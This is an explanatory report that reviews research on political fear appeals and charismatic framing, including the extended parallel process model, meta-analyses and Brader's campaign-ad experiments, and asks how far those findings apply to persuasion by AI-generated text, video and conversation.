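# Fear Appeals and Charisma in Political Messages as a Template for AI-Generated Persuasion, and Where the Template Fails

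## What fear appeals, charismatic framing and AI-generated political content are

Political campaigners have long tried to persuade people by frightening them and by asking them to follow a leader. In a fear appeal, the campaigner describes a danger and usually recommends a way to avert it. In charismatic speech, a leader makes the case by appealing to values, telling stories and showing conviction. Researchers have studied both methods for decades, mostly with messages that people wrote and delivered.

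AI systems can now write fear appeals and charismatic messages, make the pictures and video that go with them, and talk with voters one at a time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. In this report, the template is the assumption that research on human campaigners' fear appeals and charismatic framing also describes how AI-generated political content persuades. Which of that research's predictions still hold when AI produces the content depends a good deal on the kind of content and on what researchers count as an effect.

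### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to the audience and usually recommends a response to it. For example, a party might tell pensioners that its rival will cut their pensions and ask them to vote on Thursday to prevent it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a statistical review of 127 articles, distinguishes depicted fear, which is a property of the message, from the fear a person feels on receiving it. Only 71 of the 248 studies it pooled measured felt fear. Most of the evidence on fear appeals is therefore about frightening content, and researchers have inferred that the audience felt afraid.

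In the best-known early experiment on fear appeals, *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach (1953) divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into four groups. Three groups heard a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. The speaker, the facts about decay and the advice were the same in each, and only the intensity of the threat differed. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and damage to the body, and told the students that this could happen to them. The moderate version described the same dangers in a factual tone, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them. The fourth group, the control, heard no dental lecture.

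The students filled in questionnaires a week before the lecture, straight after it, and a week later. Those who heard the strong version thought it more interesting, but they also disliked it most and complained most about its content. A week after the lecture, students who had heard the minimal version reported the most change in how they brushed their teeth. They were also the least swayed by a message contradicting the lecture. Janis and Feshbach proposed that when a message arouses strong fear and its reassurance fails to relieve it, people are motivated to ignore the threat or play it down.

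Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, describe later experiments in which more fear made messages more persuasive, less persuasive or neither, along with rival theories to explain the results. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (EPPM) of 1992 makes the outcome depend on how serious the threat seems and on whether people believe they can do anything about it. Pooled results favor fear appeals more than the 1953 experiment did. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a positive average effect and no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. The literature they pooled is largely about health, however. The recommendation in a political fear appeal may start out weaker because, unlike brushing one's teeth, casting a single vote rarely averts a threat by itself.

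### Framing, charisma and charismatic framing

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations weigh more than others in the audience's judgement. In Robert Entman's 1993 definition, reproduced in *Selection and Salience*, the communicator selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more salient, and thereby promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do. In the British campaign to lift the ban on work for people seeking asylum, for example, one campaigner can present the ban as a waste of public money and another as an indignity to people who want to support themselves, even if they agree on all the facts. A fear appeal is in this sense one kind of frame, which makes the danger the consideration that counts.

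The word "charisma" comes from early Christian vocabulary, where it meant a gift of grace. The German sociologist Max Weber brought it into the study of politics. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate: the legality of rules, the sanctity of tradition, and devotion to an exceptional individual. He called the third kind charismatic authority, and described a charismatic person as someone whom others treat as having "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers or qualities".

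For Weber, charisma is valid if followers recognize it, and only their view of the leader matters to the definition. A leader who goes too long without success, or whose followers stop benefiting, will probably lose their devotion. Yet Weber hesitated to classify Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as charismatic because Smith might have been a deliberate swindler, which should not have mattered if recognition were all that counted. His hesitation is relevant to AI-generated political content because AI can produce every outward sign of conviction.

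Weber's account is also hard to test, because if charisma is whatever makes followers devoted, charismatic leaders have devoted followers by definition. Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016), in *Charisma*, make this criticism of much of the research that followed Weber. They propose defining charisma by what the leader does, as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". Under this definition, a person can be charismatic without influencing anyone, so an experimenter can put the signals into one speech, leave them out of another and compare the results.

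Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021) did this in *Just Words?*, using twelve charismatic leadership tactics, including metaphor, contrast and moral conviction. The title comes from "just words, just speeches", a refrain in a speech by Barack Obama defending the power of rhetoric to give people hope. The refrain is an adequate short example of charisma in politics. Deval Patrick, a former governor, had used it earlier, so it looks more like a signal that politicians can reuse than a personal gift.

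Charismatic framing joins the two ideas by presenting a political choice through a leader's values, story and personal qualities rather than through policy alone. A candidate who argues for rent control by recalling a childhood of evictions, and who vows never to abandon tenants, invites voters to judge the bill by the person behind it. A language model can supply the metaphors and expressions of moral conviction on request, which meets nearly all of the signalling definition of charisma, but Weber's definition also requires a person for followers to recognise.

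### Three forms of AI-generated content

AI-generated political content can reach a voter as a written message, an image or video, or a conversation. A written message, such as an email or a post, is fixed before anyone reads it. An image or video is usually fixed too, but it can include faces, voices and scenes. In a conversation, the AI system replies to what the person has just written, so different people may see different words.

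Results for one of these forms don't always hold for another. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had the same models argue for political positions in a conversation and in a static 200-word message. On a 100-point scale, conversation moved opinions 2.94 points more than the static message with OpenAI's GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more). These figures imply that the static messages shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10.

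The reason is not obvious, because conversation adds both interaction and a great deal of material. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A later experiment, in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with elite competitive debaters, helps separate the two. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and the AI's averaged 294. After the debaters were coached, the AI still led them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and typing speed, the lead disappeared, although its conversations went on for just as many turns. So a good part of AI conversation's unusual effectiveness seems to come from how much the AI can write in a short time, and a campaign poster or a ten-second clip has no room for that much material.

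Gesture, facial expression and an animated voice, three of the twelve charismatic tactics, can appear in a synthetic video of a candidate but not in a text chat. An image of a flooded street can make a threat vivid without containing any claim that a fact-checker could count. In laboratory experiments, Antonakis and colleagues found the clearest benefit from a charismatic speech when people watched it together, but people mostly talk to chatbots alone.

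Most experiments on AI persuasion have used text conversations, usually with paid participants. Someone scrolling past an AI-generated image hasn't agreed to engage with it, so a strong result from a chat study is weak evidence about political imagery, and vice versa.

### How researchers measure an effect

People who watch a leader's speeches probably liked the leader beforehand, so comparing viewers with non-viewers reveals little about the speeches' effect. Experimenters address this problem with random assignment, which lets chance decide who receives the message (the treatment group) and who does not (the control group). Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance. The treatment effect is the average outcome in the treatment group minus the average outcome in the control group.

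In *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, the psychologist Leon Festinger (1964) re-examined the dental experiment's figures to see whether changed opinions had led to changed behaviour. Each group had 50 students.

| Group | Worried about their teeth, before | Worried, after | Moved towards the recommended practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong appeal | 34% | 76% | 28% |
| Moderate appeal | 24% | 50% | 44% |
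| Minimal appeal | 22% | 46% | 50% |
| Control | 30% | 38% | 22% |

The groups started at different levels, so it makes sense to compare their increases. Worry rose by 42 percentage points in the strong group and by 8 in the control group, which had heard nothing about teeth, so the effect of the strong lecture on worry is 42 − 8 = 34 points. The same calculation for the minimal lecture gives 24 − 8 = 16 points.

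The order reverses for brushing. The strong lecture's effect is 28 − 22 = 6 points, and the minimal lecture's is 50 − 22 = 28. In a group of 50, 6 points is three students, a difference that chance could easily produce. A study that measured only worry would have found the strong lecture more effective.

Effects reported in percentage points can be misread in two ways. A rise from 22% to 28% is 6 percentage points but also a 27% increase, and headlines can use either figure. The unit is also used for two different kinds of outcome. In the conversation experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and a 10-point effect means that the average rating moved by ten, whether everyone shifted a little or a few people shifted a lot. When the outcome is signing a petition, a 10-point effect means that ten more people in every hundred signed.

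To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually use the standardised effect size, d. They divide the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a message that moves the average by 5 points has d = 5/25 = 0.2. The average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals, d = 0.29, would be about 7 points on that scale. As a rule of thumb, psychologists call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

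The comparison group matters as much as the unit. In the AI experiments, the control group typically chats about something neutral or has no persuasive conversation, so the experiments measure the effect of the whole attempt at persuasion. Antonakis and colleagues compared a charismatic speech with a plainer one of similar content and length. Workers who heard the charismatic speech produced about 17% more, and that figure measures the effect of style alone. It would be a mistake to compare its size with a chatbot's 10 points.

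### Attitude, action, persuasion and mobilisation

Researchers who study political messages measure four kinds of outcome. An attitude is how favourably someone views a policy, party or candidate. An intention is what someone expects or promises to do, and behaviour is what they then do, such as voting, donating or signing. Online engagement covers clicks, likes, shares and comments. Engagement is easy to measure but hard to interpret, since people also share posts to mock them. The dental experiment measured behaviour through students' reports of their own brushing, which are weaker evidence than direct observation.

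Festinger looked for experiments that had tested whether a changed attitude shows up in behaviour and, after a long search with help from colleagues, found three. In one, mothers of young babies read a pamphlet arguing for later toilet training. Their preferred starting age rose by 2.3 months immediately, and much of the change remained six months later. A year after the first interview, among mothers who had begun training, those who had read the pamphlet had started 1.2 months later than they first thought right, compared with 2.0 months for those who had never seen it. Festinger suspected that a change of opinion fades or stays isolated unless something in the person's surroundings supports it. He admitted that he had no data for this idea, and three studies are few.

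The AI evidence is much larger and supports the same conclusion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults about real petitions, while about a fifth of participants had a neutral chat instead. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. They also changed attitudes, but the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated.

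Political scientists' distinction between persuasion (changing what people think) and mobilisation (getting people who already agree to act) fits this result. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the attitude effects came mainly from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. A frightening message that changes nobody's mind could still bring out supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home, but a survey of attitudes would show no effect.

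## How fear appeals work

A frightening message can move people to act on a danger or make them want to stop hearing about it. Witte designed the extended parallel process model (EPPM) to predict which will happen. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) argued that the theories of the time could explain experiments in which more threat produced more persuasion, but not those in which a strong threat worked less well than a moderate one or backfired.

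The model's predictions depend on what a person believes after receiving a message, so they can differ for people who read the same words.

### Threat first, then efficacy

According to Witte, people who receive a fear appeal first appraise the threat by considering how bad the danger would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If the danger seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they think no further and the message has no effect. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988, US authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. Testing was simple and cheap, but the public response was minimal. People tended to assume their own homes had less radon than average, and they underestimated how dangerous it was.

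If the threat seems serious, people then consider whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). When a message doesn't address these questions, people rely on past experience and what they already believe.

They then weigh efficacy against threat. People who think they can deal with the danger engage in danger control. They think about how to avert it, and may change their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. People for whom the threat outweighs their efficacy engage in fear control, which means dealing with their feelings instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger, or get angry at the messenger for trying to manipulate them. Witte calls the point where perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy the critical point.

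The level of threat determines how strongly people respond. Efficacy, their confidence that they can deal with the danger, determines whether they follow the advice or become defensive. As a message becomes more frightening, confident people should therefore become steadily more likely to follow the advice, while those who see no way out should become defensive almost at once. People with moderate confidence should follow the advice more as the threat grows, until they pass the critical point and give up.

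Witte applies this to public controversies as well as to personal health. After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened. In Witte's view, the governments should have tried to raise perceived efficacy rather than lower perceived threat.

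### What Witte took from earlier theories

Witte took the distinction between danger control and fear control from Howard Leventhal's parallel process model of 1970 and added a rule for predicting which would dominate. Her account of danger control comes from Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory of 1975, in which beliefs about a threat and about the response to it motivate people to protect themselves. Witte also made fear central again. In her extended parallel process model (EPPM), beliefs about threat and efficacy lead people to accept a message, and fear leads them to reject it.

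Witte and Rogers combine threat and efficacy differently. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020), some researchers have reasoned that vulnerability, severity and efficacy should multiply, as they did in Rogers's original theory. If each runs from 0 to 10, someone who rates vulnerability and severity at 10 but efficacy at 0 has a motivation of 10 × 10 × 0 = 0, and should do nothing. Witte would expect the same person to deny the danger or resent the message. Since Rogers would roughly predict that fear appeals have no effect when efficacy is low, only a defensive reaction would favour Witte's theory over his.

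Two older theories leave efficacy out. In the linear model, more frightening messages are always more persuasive. In the curvilinear model, which grew out of Janis and Feshbach's work, persuasion peaks at a moderate level of fear, because people disengage from a message that frightens them too much. An experiment needs at least three levels of fear to tell these models apart. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples with three levels, and the average difference between high and moderate fear was d = −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. This result supports neither model. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that fear may have a maximum useful level, beyond which adding more makes no difference.

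The EPPM can accommodate this result, since an average could mix people on both sides of the critical point, but that is only weak support for it. Some individual results also look bad for the model. In a 1966 experiment by G. C. Chu, high fear beat moderate fear by d = 1.06 when efficacy was low and by only 0.36 when efficacy was high, the reverse of what one would expect from Witte's model.

The stage model of de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit (2007) predicts that the severity of a threat changes people's attitudes, while their susceptibility to it changes their intentions and behaviour. If this carries over to politics, telling voters that a flood would be catastrophic might change their opinion of flood defences, but they would be more likely to sign a petition if they thought the water would reach their own street. Tannenbaum and colleagues found partial support for the model. Messages that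 stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions, without a clear effect on behaviour. Messages that stressed only susceptibility improved intentions and behaviour, but the estimate of their effect on attitudes was too uncertain to be informative, with an interval from −0.51 to 1.47.

### A worked example

Witte turned the comparison of efficacy with threat into a formula, which became the basis of a questionnaire called the Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale. The researcher adds up a person's answers about efficacy and subtracts the total of their answers about threat. A positive score indicates danger control and a negative score indicates fear control.

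Suppose a party warns two pensioners, Ruth and George, that its rival will cut their pensions, and asks them to vote against the rival on Thursday. Each rates eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four are about threat, such as "Losing part of my pension would be a serious problem for me", and four are about efficacy, such as "Voting on Thursday would help protect my pension". The scores below come from Witte's own example, which was about AIDS and condoms.

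| | Threat | Efficacy | Efficacy minus threat | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 + 5 + 7 + 4 = 22 | 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 7 | −15 | Fear control |
| George | 6 + 5 + 7 + 4 = 22 | 6 + 5 + 7 + 5 = 23 | +1 | Danger control |

Ruth and George are equally worried about their pensions. George thinks voting would help and that he can get to the polling station, so the formula predicts that he will vote. Ruth thinks it's hopeless, so she'll probably throw the leaflet away or complain about scaremongering.

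Witte would advise the party to stop talking to Ruth about the threat, because she is already frightened enough, and to concentrate on convincing her that voting would make a difference. He would advise it to talk to George about both the threat and the difference his vote would make. But George is only just in danger control. If a second leaflet raised his threat score by two points and left his efficacy score unchanged, his overall score would fall to −1, and the model would predict fear control instead.

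*Using the risk behaviour diagnosis scale to understand Australian Aboriginal smoking* (Gould, Watt and colleagues, 2014) cites Lucy Popova's criticism that the formula records the gap between threat and efficacy but not whether either is high. For example, a third pensioner, Joan, might have a large private income and no interest in the election. She gives the lowest possible answer to all four questions about threat, for a total of 4, and scores 5 on efficacy. Her score is 5 − 4 = +1, the same as George's, but the EPPM predicts that George will act and that Joan will ignore the message.

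The zero point is also a problem, because Witte standardises the two totals before subtracting. This puts them on a comparable scale but makes the average score in any sample zero. Unless the scores are very lopsided, about half of the people will then appear to be in fear control, however confident the group is as a whole.

### How well the score predicts what people do

Witte tested the formula in two pilot studies, in which 40 and 146 students read a message about AIDS prevention. In both studies, students with positive scores had more favourable attitudes towards condoms than the other students. The two groups' intentions to use condoms did not differ significantly, and in the larger study they were almost identical (5.68 against 5.64). Six weeks later, students with positive scores reported slightly more condom use, but chance could explain the difference. Witte called the statistical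 support weak and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Gould and colleagues gave an adapted version of the questionnaire to 121 Aboriginal smokers in New South Wales. Of these, 84% had negative scores, which should have meant they were controlling their fear and had little intention of quitting. But 62% of them had a high intention to quit. The researchers concluded that the score was not diagnostic for this group, whose members tended to rate the threat from smoking higher than their efficacy.

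They had more success when they sorted people by whether threat and efficacy were each high or low. Smokers high on both were significantly more likely to intend to quit, as Witte would predict. But smokers with high threat and low efficacy, who should have been the most defensive, were not unusually so. Denial and avoidance were significantly more common only among those low on both, whom the model predicts will be indifferent. Of these 19 people, 15 scored high on denial and avoidance.

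Fear control is also difficult to measure. One item in *Examples of items from Dr. Kim Witte* (2010) is "When I sunbathe, I tend to avoid thoughts of skin cancer". Witte acknowledges that people who successfully avoid a thought may not know they are doing it. So the evidence for danger control is better than the evidence for fear control, and failing to find defensive reactions doesn't prove there were none.

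### What the pooled experiments found

Single studies like these are too small to settle much, and several groups have pooled many experiments in meta-analyses. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) examined both acceptance of messages and defensive reactions to them. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) re-analysed the studies in earlier reviews under stricter rules. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) started with the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues had collected in 2015, searched for more, and examined self-efficacy and response efficacy separately.

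| Review | Experiments included | Outcomes | Amount of evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Stronger against weaker fear appeals | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour, defensive reactions | 8 to 24 studies for each estimate of the effect of efficacy statements | Strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour most |
| Peters and colleagues | Threat and efficacy both varied, in every combination | Behaviour only | 6 studies | Threat worked only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) |
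| Tannenbaum and colleagues | A fear appeal against a milder message, a neutral one or none | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, averaged | 248 samples, 27,372 people | d = 0.29 overall |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | As for Tannenbaum, if the article described the efficacy content | Intentions and behaviour | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | d = 0.31 overall |

Witte and Allen found that strong fear appeals were more persuasive than weak ones, and that people were most defensive when a strong fear appeal came with a low-efficacy message. Telling people that the recommended action worked had an effect of d = 0.34 on intentions and 0.26 on behaviour, after Bigsby and Albarracín converted the figures to d. Telling people that they were able to take it had nearly the same effects, at 0.35 and 0.25.

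Peters and colleagues thought that flawed methods explained much of the inconsistency in the literature. To test whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy, an experimenter needs four groups that combine high or low threat with high or low efficacy. In the six studies that used this design and measured behaviour, raising the threat had no significant effect when efficacy was low. Raising efficacy had a large effect (d = 0.71), but only when the threat was high. The researchers advised campaigners to use threatening messages only if pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

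Tannenbaum and colleagues had much looser requirements, accepting experiments even if they had not varied efficacy. They included 127 of 430 candidate articles. Fear appeals with a statement about efficacy had an average effect of d = 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, these effects are about 11 and 5 points. The smaller effect was still above zero, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.29.

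The review's overall effect, d = 0.29, corresponds to multiplying the odds of change by about 1.7, using the review's own conversion. If 20% of people would have changed anyway, a fear appeal raises this to about 30%. This is a smaller effect than Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, described in PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all*, where she said that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change.

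Bigsby and Albarracín separately examined claims that a recommended action works and reassurance that people can carry it out, which earlier reviews had combined. Fear appeals that claimed the action would work had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't discuss whether it would. Reassuring people about their abilities made no apparent difference (0.29 with reassurance and 0.31 without). This suggests that a party should spend more effort persuading voters that their votes would count than telling them where the polling station is.

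But the result on self-efficacy may not be reliable. Of the 44 comparisons in which the message reassured people about their abilities, 37 also claimed that the action would work, so only seven show the effect of reassurance alone. Only one experiment that qualified for the follow-up analysis varied reassurance and the claim that the action would work independently. In that experiment, by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), a fear appeal about exercise did best with no efficacy message.

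### Whether fear appeals backfire

Peters and colleagues conclude that threats are useless without high efficacy, while Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that fear appeals nearly always help. The disagreement continued in 2018, when Kok, Peters, Ruiter and others argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on their article.

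Much of the difference comes from what each review counts as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages with and without an efficacy statement. But someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tooth decay probably already believes that brushing works and that they can do it, so their perceived efficacy is high even if the leaflet doesn't mention brushing. An average effect of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements is therefore compatible with zero effect on people who feel helpless.

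Some of the experiments in Tannenbaum's own database fit this explanation. In Wong and Cappella's (2009) test of anti-smoking messages, the effect of the fear appeal was −0.01 with low efficacy and 0.81 with high efficacy, with about 280 people at each level. In Smalec and Klingle's (2000) study, which urged people with bulimia to seek help, the corresponding effects were −0.60 and 1.40, but with only 22 people in each comparison. Peters and colleagues found similar results when they included only experiments that varied both factors. But with only six studies, they could easily miss an effect as small as 0.2.

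Fear appeals also tend to look more effective in reviews that average attitudes, intentions and behaviour than in reviews that count only behaviour, because it is easier to change what people think than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

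The choice of outcomes can't fully explain the disagreement, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found consistent results when they analysed behaviour alone. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility had a clear effect on behaviour, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.63. The treatment of efficacy probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice of outcomes does.

Neither review shows that fear appeals typically leave people less persuaded than they would have been otherwise. Peters and colleagues found no effect under low efficacy, rather than a negative one. The best test comes from messages that deliberately undermine efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the fear appeal cast doubt on whether the recommended action would work, and the average effect was still positive, at 0.23. In ten comparisons the message told people that the action would be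 difficult, and the average effect was 0.09, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.23. If low efficacy regularly made fear appeals backfire, these messages should have had negative effects.

There is still reason to think some fear appeals backfire with some people. About 85% of the variation among Tannenbaum's results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so effects vary widely around the average. The lowest average for any category was −0.11, for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. That category had only 18 samples, and its interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18. *Fear and Death* (2013), a conference paper that pooled 80 studies, did report a backfire effect when a message implied a threat of death without stating it and efficacy was low.

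Frightening people is much easier than persuading them. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, found that threatening road-safety messages had a large effect on how afraid people felt. But in Tannenbaum's 27 samples on driving safety, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.11, and may have been zero. An image or speech that visibly alarms its audience might therefore do very little to change what people think or do.

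### From health to politics

In Tannenbaum's review, 202 samples involved health messages and only 43 did not. The two groups had similar average effects (0.28 and 0.31), which gives some weak support for applying the results outside health. At least one of the articles was about election campaigns, and a separate literature covers fear in campaign advertising.

In Bigsby and Albarracín's results by topic, fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55 on intentions and behaviour, while those about the environment and society had an effect of 0.06. The second figure rests on only 11 comparisons, and the studies differed in other ways too. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if response efficacy is important. Cancer screening can reduce a person's own risk, whereas recycling, like voting, achieves little unless many others join in. A political campaigner therefore has to convince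 people that enough others will take part, which is harder than convincing them that sunscreen prevents burns. An AI system could at least find out through conversation which doubts a voter has about acting, and experiments on AI and political action provide some evidence on whether this helps.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice as much effect when they recommended something people need to do only once (an effect size of 0.43) as when they recommended something people must keep doing (0.21). This gives politics an advantage over many health campaigns, because voting in an election, signing a petition and making a donation are closer to getting a vaccination than to taking up exercise.

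The distinction between danger control and fear control is also harder to apply in politics. Witte's examples of fear control include angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor. In a health campaign, anger at the authorities is a sign that the message has failed. But people who protest against a reactor may be trying to close it, which would remove the danger. Witte quotes an environmental activist who got involved for the sake of their children and said, "I stayed in it because I got so angry". Under the EPPM, that anger is a way of coping with fear, but a political campaigner would count it as a success.

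## Fear and framing in election campaigns

A person can do little alone when a fear appeal calls for a vote rather than a health precaution, because everyone usually faces the same threat. *Anxiety in Democratic Life* (Albertson and Gadarian, 2015) quotes other researchers' example of a family that stocks up on gas masks for fear of terrorism. The masks might protect the family, but they won't make an attack less likely.

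Unlike a dental health campaign, an election campaign also has a rival candidate, who will tell voters that the danger is exaggerated or that the proposed remedy won't work.

Some political fear appeals seek the public's acquiescence rather than its votes. *From Emotion to Expression* (Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner, 2026) describes securitisation theory, in which leaders present an issue as a threat to the nation's existence so that the public will accept extraordinary measures. Its example is the expansion of executive power in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The public only has to accept such measures, so it hardly matters whether people feel able to avert the threat themselves. That feeling matters more for a campaign advertisement, which has to get people to act.

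### An advertisement with weak efficacy

Suppose Elena Marsh is running for mayor of Millbrook. Her campaign makes a 30-second video of an ambulance stuck in traffic at night. The narrator says: "Millbrook's emergency department closes in March. The next one is forty minutes away. Would your child have forty minutes? Vote Elena Marsh on Thursday." The EPPM focuses on four beliefs.

| Belief | What the advertisement offers | How the opponent could reply |
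|---|---|---|
| Severity | A child could die on the way to hospital | A new clinic will treat most emergencies |
| Susceptibility | The department closes in March, and any family might need it | The health board hasn't made a decision |
| Response efficacy | "Vote Elena Marsh" | Mayors have no power over hospitals |
| Self-efficacy | The date of the election | Probably none, since most people know how to vote |

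The advertisement's weak point is response efficacy. Viewers have to believe that their votes will help Marsh win, that she will then try to save the department, and that a mayor can do so. The advertisement gives them no reason to believe any of this.

Even a viewer who trusts Marsh completely can do little to protect the department by voting for her. Suppose a resident thinks the department has a 30% chance of surviving under the current mayor and a 70% chance under Marsh. Electing her would raise its chances by 40 percentage points. But if one vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the election, casting it raises the department's chances by only 0.4 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 25,000. According to the EPPM, a frightened resident who thinks this way should end up in fear control.

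Few people do this calculation, and many who could do it vote anyway. *Rethinking Political Participation* points out that participation sometimes rises even as it becomes harder, so difficulty can't be all that matters. People may vote out of duty, or because of what voters like them can achieve together. Marsh could encourage people to think about what they can achieve together by mentioning that 212 votes decided the last election. She could also describe how she kept the fire station open as a councillor.

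Weak efficacy should be more of a problem for turnout than for the choice of candidate, so a fear appeal should be better at changing how people vote than at getting them to the polls. Residents who always vote don't need convincing that voting is worthwhile, only that Marsh would do more for the hospital than her opponent.

### Affective intelligence theory

Political scientists who study emotion in campaigns more often start from affective intelligence theory than from the EPPM. *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (Marcus, Neuman and MacKuen, 2000) proposed that two emotional systems guide political behaviour. The disposition system manages habits, such as always voting for the same party, and enthusiasm strengthens them. When the surveillance system detects a new threat, the person becomes anxious, stops relying on habit and looks for information.

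For example, a loyal Democrat who feels enthusiastic about the party's candidate will probably vote for that candidate without much thought. If something about the candidate makes the same person anxious, they will probably read more about the election and compare the candidates on their merits.

This is a more hopeful account of fear than Witte's, in which frightened people who feel helpless turn away from the subject. Both accounts could be right about different people. Albertson and Gadarian expect anxiety to increase attention to politics in general, but they accept that people who feel ill-equipped to deal with a threat may avoid information about it.

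The role of enthusiasm is less clear. *The Weight of Passion* points out that enthusiasm is a result of behaviour in the diagram Marcus and colleagues use, but later in their book it also seems to trigger habits. This matters to campaigners because uplifting music can make supporters more loyal only if enthusiasm is a cause of behaviour.

Much of the original evidence came from national surveys of American voters, in which anxious people relied less on party loyalty. But a recession could make Republicans both anxious about a Republican president and willing to vote against him, even if the anxiety had no effect on their vote. Deciding to abandon their party could also make people anxious. Ted Brader, a political scientist, used experiments to test whether the emotions themselves made a difference.

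### Brader's experiments

Brader (2005), in *Striking a Responsive Chord*, studied the 1998 Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts between Scott Harshbarger, the attorney general, and Patricia McGovern, a former state senator. Over the ten weeks before the vote, 286 adults from 11 communities watched a local news programme. Brader told them he was studying what people learn from television news. The commercial break included one political advertisement, shown after three ordinary commercials.

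Brader wanted to separate the effect of emotion from the effect of the argument, so he kept the words the same and changed only the pictures and music. In the fear experiment, everyone heard a negative script about crime or schools, which warned that "a generation of young people is in danger". Some people heard it with plain pictures of local communities and government buildings, and no music. Others heard it with grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use, and tense, discordant music. In the enthusiasm experiment, the script was positive, and the emotional version had uplifting music and colourful pictures of children. Half the scripts promoted Harshbarger and half promoted McGovern.

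The table shows how much the emotional pictures and music changed each outcome. A dagger (†) marks differences that Brader reports as statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Enthusiasm cues (116 people) | Fear cues (118 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the campaign, from 0 to 1 | +0.10† | −0.02 |
| Said they would definitely vote | +29 points† | +8 points |
| Kept the same candidate preference | +16 points† | −8 points |
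| Came to prefer the advertised candidate | −10 points | +26 points† |
| Remembered a news item on the same theme | −13 points | +21 points† |
| Wanted to hear more about a related issue | +8 points | +16 points |

The pattern fits affective intelligence theory well. Enthusiasm made people more eager to vote and more settled in their choice, while fear made them easier to persuade. Brader also estimated how much different considerations contributed to people's choices. With fear cues, the share due to their earlier preference fell from 21% to 2%, and their views of the candidates' policies and personal qualities counted for more. With enthusiasm cues, the share due to earlier preference rose from 14% to 37%.

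The results also fit the expectation that weak efficacy limits turnout more than it limits the choice of candidate. Brader's negative scripts ended by telling people whom to vote for, which is about as much efficacy as most political advertisements offer. Fear changed which candidate people preferred but had no clear effect on whether they intended to vote. Brader cites a study of the 1980 election in which anxiety was associated with greater interest in the campaign only among people with high efficacy, as Witte would predict.

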